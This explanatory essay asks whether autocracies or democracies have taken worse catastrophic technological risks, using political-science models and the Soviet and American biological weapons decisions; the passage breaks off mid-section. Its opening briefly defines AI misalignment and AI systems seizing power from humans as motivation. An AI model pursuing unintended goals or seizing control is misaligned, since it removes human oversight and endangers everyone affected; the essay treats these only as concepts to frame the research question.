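# The record of autocracies and democracies on catastrophic technological risk

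## What is being compared, and what would count as evidence?

The question is whether autocracies, where few people hold power, have taken more or worse catastrophic technological risks than democracies, where power is divided. A catastrophic technological risk is a chance that developing or using a technology will cause mass death or lasting damage on a very large scale. During the twentieth century, governments built nuclear arsenals and reactors, bred pathogens as weapons and forced untested farming methods on entire countries. Some of these governments answered to no one or only to a party committee, while others had to answer to voters, courts and a free press.

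AI has drawn more people to this question. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns that advanced AI could leave a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Many people who share that worry also fear that AI systems will escape human control. If concentrated power makes technological catastrophe more likely, preventing the first outcome might also lower the risk of the second, and history is one of the few ways to check whether concentrated power has that effect. 80,000 Hours thinks the net effect is unclear, because a sole developer would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, but the struggle to become the sole developer could push everyone to take bigger risks. Readers of *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, have argued both sides.

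The terms of that debate are easy to confuse. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. AI takeover is the loss of human control over society to misaligned systems, though Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the word only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. AI-enabled power concentration occurs when a small group of people gains extreme power by controlling advanced AI that obeys them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call it extreme only if the group also uses its power to severely disempower a majority of people and entrenches itself so firmly that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. Takeover need not concentrate power, because, as *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* points out, a large number of AI systems could end up sharing it, with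 no humans among them.

### Regime type

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Political scientists who study autocracies either place countries on a scale or sort them into types.

Polity is the older of the two best-known scales. Its six components record how a country recruits its chief executive, how far others constrain that executive, and how political competition works, according to UCF's library guide *The Polity Project*. Scores run from −10 to +10, and the threshold for democracy is +6. Our World in Data republishes the scores on a scale from 0 to 20. The other scale is the Liberal Democracy Index from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections and political freedoms with the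 strength of the checks on the executive.

V-Dem also uses its data to classify countries into four types of regime. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not sufficiently free and fair. An electoral democracy meets that standard, and a liberal democracy adds legislative and judicial constraints, civil liberties and equality before the law. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Twenty-one of those countries were so close to the line between autocracy and democracy that measurement error could put them on the wrong side, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

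The two projects disagree about the United States. The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, scores the country 0 from January 2025 and no longer considers it a democracy. Nord and colleagues give it 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index and class it as an electoral democracy. Both rate its most recent elections as competitive and find that checks on the president have weakened sharply, but they differ on how much the loss of a check should count when classifying a regime. Polity's published data stop at 2018, and its US government funding ended in February 2020, so statistical work that relies on those data does not cover the period in dispute.

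A single score also hides large differences among autocracies. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and classified them by which interests are represented in the leadership group and whether those interests can constrain the dictator. A dominant party constrains the leader in party autocracies, and the officer corps does so in military ones. In a personalist regime, one leader dominates the party, army and bureaucracy. A junta and a personalist dictatorship may have identical formal institutions and ruling coalitions of the same relative size, but the junta's officers can constrain their leader. Polity scores can miss such differences. When officers from one ethnic group overthrow a junta drawn from another, Geddes and colleagues record a new regime, even if the two regimes have similar scores.

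The choice of data can reverse a finding. Geddes and colleagues estimate that researchers who treat each change of leader as the fall of a regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent, while those who count an autocracy as over only when the Polity dataset registers a democracy overestimate its survival by 100 percent. A well-known study by Adam Przeworski and coauthors concluded that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. Its data could show only that crises do not make democratization more likely, because they recorded no change when one dictatorship replaced another. Pooling one-man rule with rule by committee could lead to the same error in claims about dictatorship and disaster.

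### Power concentration

Regime type is mostly about how rulers gain, keep and lose office. Power concentration is about how few people can make a major decision without anyone else's consent, and it comes in degrees. By this measure, a ruling committee whose members must agree is less concentrated than a dictator whose aides can't block his decisions, though neither faces free elections. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, describes the usual obstacle to such concentration, which is that leaders have needed soldiers who could refuse an order and officials who could delay it.

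The concentration of power also varies within democracies, and it can rise even when elections do not change. V-Dem's index of legislative constraints on the US executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in more than a century, and its index of judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The electoral scores held steady, in part because V-Dem reassesses election-specific indicators only in election years.

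Pluralism, the division of power among independent bodies such as courts, legislatures, the press, firms and opposition parties, also varies from one decision to the next. A highly pluralistic country can still leave a secret weapons programme to six people, because a court cannot stop a programme it does not know about. Comparing secret programmes is therefore a useful way to test where the danger comes from. If it comes from the lack of elections, these programmes should still be safer in democracies than in autocracies, but if it comes from concentrated power, they should be about equally safe in both.

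### Three outcomes

"Doing badly" on technological risk can refer to risk-taking, accidents, or a poor response to a danger or accident. Risk-taking is the decision to run a danger, and it is fair to judge it by what the deciders knew beforehand. An accident is the harmful event itself, which depends on engineering, training and chance as well as on the decision. The response can involve concealment, which means withholding knowledge of a danger or an accident from those who could be harmed or could correct it. It can also involve error correction, the process by which people notice, report, challenge and reverse a dangerous decision. Concealment usually slows correction, but does not always prevent it, since a ministry can quietly repair every reactor of a faulty design. Disclosure does not guarantee correction either, because a government may publish a hazard and then leave it in place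 for thirty years.

Suppose an elected government lets a company store a toxic gas at a plant beside a large city. Engineers estimate a 1 in 200 chance of a major release each year and a likely toll of 10,000 deaths. Ministers read the estimate and approve the plant anyway because it brings jobs. A dictator approves a similar plant in a sparsely populated area, where engineers estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance each year and a likely toll of 1,000. The elected government has accepted an expected 50 deaths a year, a hundred times the dictator's 0.5.

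The democracy's plant has about a 95 percent chance of getting through its first ten years without a release, and it does. In the sixth year an inspector finds a corroded valve, a newspaper reports it, and the company replaces the valve within a week. The dictator's plant leaks in its fourth year. Officials forbid doctors to name the gas, and 1,000 people die, 400 of whom would have lived with the right treatment.

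The dictatorship was unlucky rather than reckless, though judging by the death toll would suggest otherwise. Its later secrecy alone caused 400 deaths. The democracy made a much worse decision but was lucky, and it handled the faulty valve well.

### Five questions for any case

Keeping the outcomes apart is harder with real events, where the documents are patchy and everybody already knows how the story ended. Five questions help:

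1. Who decided? The answer should be a number of people and their offices. "The regime" is not an answer, since the choice may have been a dictator's, a ministry's or a night-shift manager's.
2. Who could have stopped it? A veto is the power of a person or body to stop a decision that others want to take. A veto on paper counts for little if using it would have cost the holder a career or a life.
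3. Who knew? This covers both the danger beforehand and the accident afterwards, and it separates those who hid a hazard from those who never saw it.
4. How long did correction take? The clock should start when the first insider recognised the problem. Starting it at public disclosure flatters whoever kept the secret longest.
5. Who bore the harm? Voters can punish a government that poisons them. Foreigners, colonial subjects and people not yet born cannot, so a democracy's record may look quite different where the victims had no vote.

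The first two questions measure how concentrated power was over the particular decision, regardless of the country's score. The third and fourth are about concealment and correction. Judging whether the original risk was worth taking also requires an estimate of the odds as they looked at the time.

### Traps in the evidence

Careful answers about individual cases are not enough to compare autocracies with democracies. Most basically, they don't measure exposure, meaning how many sites each state ran and for how long. A state with three reactor accidents in 3,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) has a better record than a state with one accident in 200. Researchers can calculate reactor-years for civilian reactors, but nobody has a complete count of the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, especially secret ones, or of their years in operation.

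The numerator, the count of accidents, is no more reliable, because the states being compared often control the news of their own accidents. Suppose journalists in a democracy uncover four accidents in five, while censors in an autocracy let through one in five. Equal published totals would then mean four times as many accidents in the autocracy. Nobody knows the real fractions. Censorship makes accidents in autocracies look rarer, but it also makes the typical one look worse than it was, because small accidents are the easiest to hide and outsiders hear disproportionately about the enormous ones. Democracies have hidden accidents too, chiefly in military programmes, though their archives have tended to open sooner. V-Dem's index includes freedom of the media, so a finding that low-scoring states conceal more is partly true by construction.

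Wealth and war also complicate the comparison. Rich countries are more likely to be stable democracies, and they can also afford containment buildings and inspectors, so an accident in a poor autocracy may be due more to poverty than to autocracy. War leads governments of every kind to accept dangers they would refuse in peacetime. Comparing countries with similar incomes and facing similar security threats would address both problems, but it can overcorrect. Geddes and colleagues cite several studies in which dictators who feared punishment after losing office were more likely to start wars. If autocracy helps to cause war, and war leads to reckless use of technology, then holding war constant hides part of autocracy's effect on technological risk.

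Near misses are mostly absent from the record. A reactor that almost melted down, or a missile crew that almost fired, may reveal as much about risk-taking as a disaster does, but it kills no one and often leaves no public file. Histories based on disasters therefore omit most of the risks that states took without disaster, and there is no reason to think these omissions are equally common for autocracies and democracies.

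The Soviet Union supplies most of the famous autocratic cases. Biopreparat (its biological weapons organisation), the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl and Lysenkoism (the state-backed rejection of genetics) all took place under one ruling party, one secret police and one system of planning, so they share whatever was peculiar to that country. In survey statistics, *n* cases with an average correlation of *ρ* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent cases. Ten Soviet cases would count as about 1.2 independent cases if their correlation were 0.8, and about 2.7 if it were 0.3. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but it is unlikely to be low.

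Some comparisons avoid the problem better than others. Soviet rule changed from Stalin's personal dictatorship to a more collective leadership after 1953, so comparing the two periods varies the concentration of power while keeping the country and the party the same. Comparing rival programmes in the same technology and decade, such as Soviet and American work on biological weapons, holds the science and the Cold War roughly constant. Autocracies with no Soviet inheritance would be better evidence than either, but few of them ran large nuclear or biological programmes. Mao's China is the obvious candidate, but it took its early institutions and much of its agronomy from Moscow.

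## Why might concentrated power make dangerous technology more or less likely?

Theories of dictatorship make conflicting predictions about technological risk. Fear can stop bad news from reaching a ruler, and a ruler with few supporters may have little reason to pay for anyone else's safety. But a secure ruler in effect owns the country and would suffer much of the loss from a disaster, and a sole decision-maker has no rival to race against. Economists and political scientists developed most of these ideas to explain revolts, taxes and growth, so they may not always apply to reactors and pathogens.

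### Fear and bad news

A ruler who punishes critics soon stops hearing criticism. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him every available prize for it, and some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner, so Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

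*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models the idea. A ruler is popular with probability *p*. If he is popular, the public signal always shows support. If he is unpopular, it still shows support with probability *q*, which is higher in more repressive regimes. After seeing a show of support, the ruler should therefore put the chance that he is popular at *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). In the model, citizens feign support, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, when the punishment for honesty would be worse than the discomfort of lying.

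The same arithmetic applies to a technical report. Suppose a minister thinks a reactor design has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and engineers always approve a sound design. If they approve an unsound design 10 percent of the time, their approval should raise his confidence to about 98 percent. If fear makes them approve an unsound design 90 percent of the time, their approval should raise his confidence only to about 82 percent, and his chance of hearing about a real flaw falls from 90 percent to 10 percent.

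Frightened engineers may also fail to learn that their colleagues share their doubts. Gehlbach and colleagues cite the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's argument that the extent of discontent in East Germany became common knowledge only after people protested. Similarly, ten engineers could all doubt the same valve while each thought the other nine trusted it.

But a sensible dictator knows this and can discount what he hears. Gehlbach and colleagues find that the dilemma disappears in mildly repressive regimes, where shows of support are mostly genuine. In very repressive ones, the ruler distrusts any show of support and mobilises his security forces anyway, which costs him little because they are already on the payroll. At moderate levels of repression, however, a ruler may gamble that the support is real, provided his chance of being popular was low enough to begin with. Their example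 of a ruler who lost the gamble is Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania, who died within four days of being jeered by a crowd in Bucharest in 1989.

Putting a containment building around every reactor, whatever the engineers report, would be the technological equivalent of mobilising the police. It costs far more than calling out police who are already on duty, so a badly informed ruler seems less likely to do it. But he can also send rival inspectors to find out the truth, and physical faults such as cracked pipes are easier to measure than people's opinions.

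If the dictator's dilemma matters for technology, it should mainly lead subordinates to conceal hazards and make errors harder to correct. Even a ruler who dislikes risk may run a danger because nobody dared to mention it to him. The best evidence would be a case in which subordinates recognised a hazard but kept quiet out of fear, and the ruler would have acted if he had known. If the ruler knew and went ahead anyway, the dilemma does not explain his decision.

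### Who pays for safety

Even a well-informed ruler may decide that safety is not worth the money. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) formally sets out *selectorate theory*, in which every leader depends on a winning coalition, the smallest group whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. Its members come from the selectorate, which is everyone with an institutional say in choosing leaders. A leader can spend on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies for the coalition, or on public goods, which benefit everyone.

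In their example, a leader has $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can offer them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can offer them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good.

Preventing accidents is a public good too. Suppose prevention costs 20 units and is worth 0.5 units to each supporter. A ruler with 10 supporters would have to take 2 units from each, four times what they would gain, so he refuses. A ruler with 1,000 supporters takes 0.02 units from each and buys it. More generally, if prevention costs *C* and is worth *b* to each of *W* supporters, the ruler buys it when *b* is greater than *C*/*W*. In this example, he buys it if he has more than 40 supporters.

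The size of the selectorate, *S*, determines how badly a ruler can perform before his supporters desert him. If the ruling coalition has *W* places, a supporter who helps a challenger into office has only a *W*/*S* chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. In a selectorate of 10,000, that chance is one in two if the coalition has 5,000 places, but one in a thousand if it has 10, so the supporter stays loyal. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, conclude that for autocrats "bad policy is often good politics". A dictator might therefore stay in power after an accident that would force a prime minister out.

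A ruler might also know of a danger and choose to hide it from the public. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extend selectorate theory to leaders who face a revolt. Some suppress freedom of information because it helps rebels organise, while others placate people with more public goods. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue.

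The 20-unit example assumes that supporters gain little from prevention. If an accident would kill them, prevention could easily be worth more than 2 units to each, and even the ruler with 10 supporters would fund it. Selectorate theory therefore predicts the greatest neglect where the victims are outsiders, such as prisoners or people in a remote province. It predicts much less difference between regimes when a danger threatens the ruler and supporters as much as outsiders.

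The theory is about power concentration more than about elections. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between coalition size and democracy at the two extremes, but only 0.63 in between. On their scales from 0 to 1, India generally scored at least 0.90 for democracy and 0.75 for coalition size. Its coalition score was lower because in many constituencies a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so politicians needed to please only the patrons. The statistical support is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008) re-estimated the theory's main results in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* and found that the most important ones no longer held.

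### The ruler as owner

As a student, the economist Mancur Olson read about a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best form of government. The villager reasoned that a king owns the country and so fixes what goes wrong, as a homeowner fixes faulty wiring. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) builds a theory around that remark. A roving bandit steals everything and leaves, while a stationary bandit settles down and steals through regular taxes. The stationary bandit does better if his subjects prosper, so he keeps order and provides other public goods. Olson called this stake in the country's prosperity an *encompassing interest* and measured it by the share of national income that the ruler receives.

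Suppose the same 20-unit prevention measure would avert accidents expected to cost 90 units of national income. An autocrat who collects a third of national income in tax would lose 30 units from the accidents, so he pays for the measure. A typical American lobby, by Olson's estimate, represents less than 1 percent of the country's income-earning capacity. It would lose less than 0.9 units from the accidents, so it will oppose any measure that costs its members more than that. If such lobbies control safety policy in a democracy, the autocrat's country will be safer.

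Selectorate theory and Olson's theory can thus lead to opposite conclusions about the same measure. Olson's ruler is secure enough to care about future revenue, whereas the ruler in selectorate theory must keep matching what a challenger could offer his supporters. How secure a ruler feels may therefore matter as much as how much power he has.

Olson thought a democratic majority had more reason than an autocrat to protect a country, because its members earn income in the market as well as controlling the taxes. If the majority earns a third of national income and taxes take another third, it would lose 60 of the 90 units. It should therefore be willing to buy a measure costing 50, which the autocrat would reject. An autocrat has the advantage only over a democracy in which narrow interests make the decisions.

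An autocrat also needs a long horizon to invest in prevention. If prevention costs 20 units and saves his treasury 3 a year, he needs almost seven years to earn the money back, and he won't spend it if he expects to fall within four. In Olson's account, a ruler with no reason to care about the future has the incentives of a roving bandit. Many autocrats have had short horizons, partly because no independent body can guarantee an orderly succession. Olson conceded that democratic leaders' horizons are "perhaps even shorter". A stable democracy makes up for this with laws and courts that outlast its leaders, which is why people there set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. A safety inspectorate that survives a change of government could provide the same continuity for a reactor, but elected leaders still have a reason to put off bad news or unpopular spending until after an election.

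A more basic objection is that rulers want things other than money. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) points out that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as a profit-maximiser, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson himself wrote that the harm from autocracy comes mostly from rulers' appetites for military power, prestige and territory. This objection is serious for dangerous technology, because the technology may be exactly what the ruler wants. A ruler's stake in the country is a good reason to reduce hazards there, but it does not stop the ruler from keeping dangerous weapons.

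If Olson is right, secure autocrats should guard against hazards that threaten their revenue, and insecure ones should neglect them. Democracies should do worst where a single industry dominates the policy meant to regulate it.

### Better and worse rulers

Concentrated power may also make results more extreme without making them worse on average. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares a society to a fortune run by fallible investment managers. If managers are picked at random from the same pool, one manager will earn the same return on average as twenty. But the return varies more with one manager because it depends entirely on that person's ability, whereas the good and bad choices of twenty partly cancel out. Sah contrasts Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Park Chung-hee's South Korea with Idi Amin's Uganda.

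Higher volatility alone makes catastrophe more likely. If a country's performance under one ruler follows a normal distribution, and a catastrophe is anything more than two standard deviations below the average, the chance of catastrophe is about 2.3 percent. If four independent people each control a quarter of the country's affairs instead, the standard deviation halves. The same threshold is then four standard deviations below the average, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 0.003 percent. The chance of an equally extreme success falls by the same amount.

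Sah doubts that a centralised state can make up for having few leaders by choosing them more carefully, because nobody can fully foresee which abilities a society will need, and a larger group is more likely to include them. He also warns that one bad dictator can leave a country too weak to recover for a long time.

If Sah is right, autocracies should have both the best and the worst records on technological risk, and a list of famous disasters would show only the worst. His argument also assumes that each person controls only part of the outcome. If one person could cause a catastrophe alone, dividing power among several people could make it more likely.

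### Fewer competitors

Rivals who want to finish first have a reason to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and noted that the model also applies to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

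If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, reducing safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Reducing safety also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, which is at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that is 1 or more. Below full safety, the risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with both the number of teams, *n*, and their enmity, *e*.

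Information changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to the same maximum. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
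|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams can occasionally lower the risk. When capability matters much more than corner-cutting (*μ* = 5), *e* = 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

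A single team has no rivals, so in this model it has no reason to sacrifice safety. This is an argument for concentrating power, but the model doesn't include regime type. A dictator can merge all the teams in his own country but not those abroad, and two hostile dictatorships may be more dangerous than two competing firms. In the top row of the table, the risk is 50 percent with two bitter enemies and zero with two milder rivals, but it rises to 60 percent with five milder rivals. If racing explains a dangerous programme, the records should show that decision-makers cut precautions because they were afraid of coming second.

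### Vetoes and the unilateralist's curse

Having several actors can be dangerous even if they share the same goals and have no wish to race. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a certain step alone, and will do so if they think it is beneficial. When the step is harmful, the most optimistic member decides the outcome, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is too optimistic, a problem called the *unilateralist's curse*. If each of *N* members has an independent chance *p* of wrongly approving the step, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

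Under pluralism, many people may be free to act. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Pluralism can also give many people the power to block a technology. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Adding veto players makes change harder, especially if their preferences are far apart. If every member of a group has a veto, a technology goes ahead only when the most pessimistic member accepts it.

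Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, point out that organisations differ in how they "aggregate" individual errors, as well as in which errors individuals make. If five judges each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful step, the group's chance of error depends greatly on the rule for combining their opinions. The rule matters less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. In the last two columns below, all five share a single judgement with probability *r* and otherwise judge independently. The chance of a wrong decision is then *rp* + (1 − *r*) × (the chance with independent judges), where *p* is each judge's 10 percent chance of error and *r* is also the correlation between any two judges' errors.

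| Whose approval is enough | Formula if independent | Independent | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 1 − (1 − *p*)^5 | 41% | 25% | 13% |
| One ruler | *p* | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A majority | 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ | 0.9% | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| All five together | *p*⁵ | 0.001% | 5.0% | 9.0% |

Requiring unanimity among independent judges is ten thousand times safer than relying on one ruler. If their judgments have a correlation of 0.5, it is only twice as safe, and at 0.9 it is hardly any safer. The size of a committee is therefore a poor guide to how safe its decisions are. Five politburo members who fear the same general secretary may be little better than one judge, which is how the dictator's dilemma can cancel the benefit of collective rule. Five elected officials who rely on the same secret briefing have a similar problem. Tsebelis reached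 the related conclusion that a new veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones adds no further obstacle to change.

Vetoes can also block good decisions. If each of five judges independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good step, a unanimity rule will block it 41 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such "spoiling" as the same curse, with one actor blocking a good step instead of taking a bad one, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. For technology, the most worrying case is a dangerous plant that is already running, since closing it is a change that any veto player can prevent. Vetoes should therefore make states less likely to start something dangerous but slower to stop it. A state can avoid this delay by requiring unanimous approval to keep a plant running as well as to open it, so that any one inspector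 can shut it down.

Putting one person in charge removes the bias towards action that Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. In one version they discuss, the tallest member of the group always decides. This gives no protection against that person's own mistakes, and Bostrom and colleagues think a majority vote is more robust and more likely to win acceptance. Groups can also agree to hold back, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they had settled on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year.

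Another remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that whether the curse affects an agent depends on how that agent reasons. Another post goes further in its title, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most others with access presumably thought he should not.

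Independent action is most useful against technological risk when people leak information about hidden hazards. If 50 people know about a hazard and each independently has a 10 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that it comes out is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance that it comes out falls to 39 percent. The same formula implies that a harmful experiment is more likely in a free country, but a cover-up is harder to maintain there.

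Pluralism should reduce risk-taking when it gives more people a veto, but it can increase risk-taking when it lets more people act independently. Most democracies do both. Suppose that five laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly wanting to run a dangerous experiment, and that they need permission from an independent regulator, who has a 10 percent chance of wrongly giving it. The experiment goes ahead in 4.1 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent under a single ruler who errs as often as each laboratory. If the laboratories gain control of the regulator, it goes ahead in 41 percent.

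## Why did the Soviet Union expand its biological weapons programme when the United States ended its own?

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. About two years later, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own. Both governments then signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and the Soviet Union violated it from the time it came into force in 1975. The American and Soviet decisions are among the closest examples to a controlled comparison of a democracy and an autocracy.

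The evidence is much better for the American decision, because most of the American records are public and the Soviet records of the decision are still secret. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) reconstructs the Soviet decision from memoirs, Russian journalism and interviews with former weapons scientists, none of whom had the clearance to learn how the leadership reached it.

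Before 1969, democracies had been as willing as autocracies to develop biological weapons. Zilinskas dates the Soviet programme to 1928 and thinks only Japan had one of similar size when the Second World War began. But France, Britain, Canada and the United States also ran programmes in the 1930s or 1940s, while Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy had no offensive programme. According to Guillemin's *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (2002), the United States had the most aggressive programme after the war.

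### Nixon's decision

The policy review behind the American decision began amid public embarrassment over chemical weapons, according to a 2009 study by Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan for the National Defense University. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah, after an aircraft sprayed nerve agent there. The army compensated the ranchers without accepting blame. A television documentary in early 1969 prompted Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, to question the army publicly, and that summer the press revealed a nerve-gas leak at an American base on Okinawa.

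In April 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Pentagon analysts and the president's science advisers saw little use for the biological ones, which acted slowly, depended on the weather and added almost nothing to nuclear deterrence. They could also become a cheap weapon for poorer countries, so the United States had little to gain from proving they worked. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, lobbied for the same conclusion. He had already encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012).

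The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep some capability, but Laird did not support them. Nixon announced his decision a week after the National Security Council discussed it, and kept only research on defences. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the programme he ended had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort.

Congress and the press helped bring about the review, but their influence on its result is less clear. Most of the outcry was about nerve gas, which Nixon kept, promising only not to use it first. He also continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam despite protests around the world. He gave up the weapons that his defence department valued least. If the department had thought biological weapons were essential, the same public pressure might well have failed.

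### The Soviet decision

Some Soviet officers had similar doubts. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, recalled that its work in the late 1960s was so unproductive that the military command considered closing the programme, and a faction in the defence ministry thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. If that faction had won, both superpowers might have given up biological weapons for much the same reason.

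Zilinskas credits the Soviet expansion to two men, Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov was a biochemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind, partly because of Lysenkoism, and he seems to have concluded that the state would pay for modern genetics only if it promised weapons. He reportedly said that the party would refuse to fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, although Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal. Several former weapons scientists said Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research. Smirnov, his ally, had directed the programme since the 1950s and needed an argument to use against the sceptics.

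Few people were in a position to object. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked thinking about military questions, and his Politburo left them to the Ministry of Defence. Once officials heard that Brezhnev favoured something, they understood that "there is an opinion" and carried it out without question. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal, so very few officials had clearance. Many of the bodies that normally helped choose new weapons had no say because they knew almost nothing about biotechnology. The leading biologists did understand it, but they had a reason not to object because the programme was going to fund their laboratories.

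Brezhnev's support mattered, but he was far from deciding alone. The generals who defined the threat also chose the weapons to meet it. A military lobby and a scientific one captured Soviet policy, as Olson had warned narrow interests could do in a democracy. The American programme also had military defenders, but they had to persuade a defense secretary who was facing questions from Congress.

Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the expanded programme, divided among the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat was nominally a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, but it took its orders from the General Staff. The country's large civilian biotechnology industry made its institutes look ordinary. Rimmington (2021), in *The Soviet Union's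 Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, dates Biopreparat's creation to 1974 and puts its staff at more than 30,000 at its height. The ministries also had their own weapons scientists, so the programme's total staff must have been higher.

The treaty did little to hinder the Soviet expansion. Britain's original draft provided for on-site inspections and banned research, but the text that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated left out both provisions. Each superpower therefore had to rely on its spies to find out whether the other was cheating.

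### Did Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating?

Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders believed the American programme had continued in secret, which would make their expansion look more like a mistaken response to a threat than recklessness. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists in compulsory briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that his tour was superficial.

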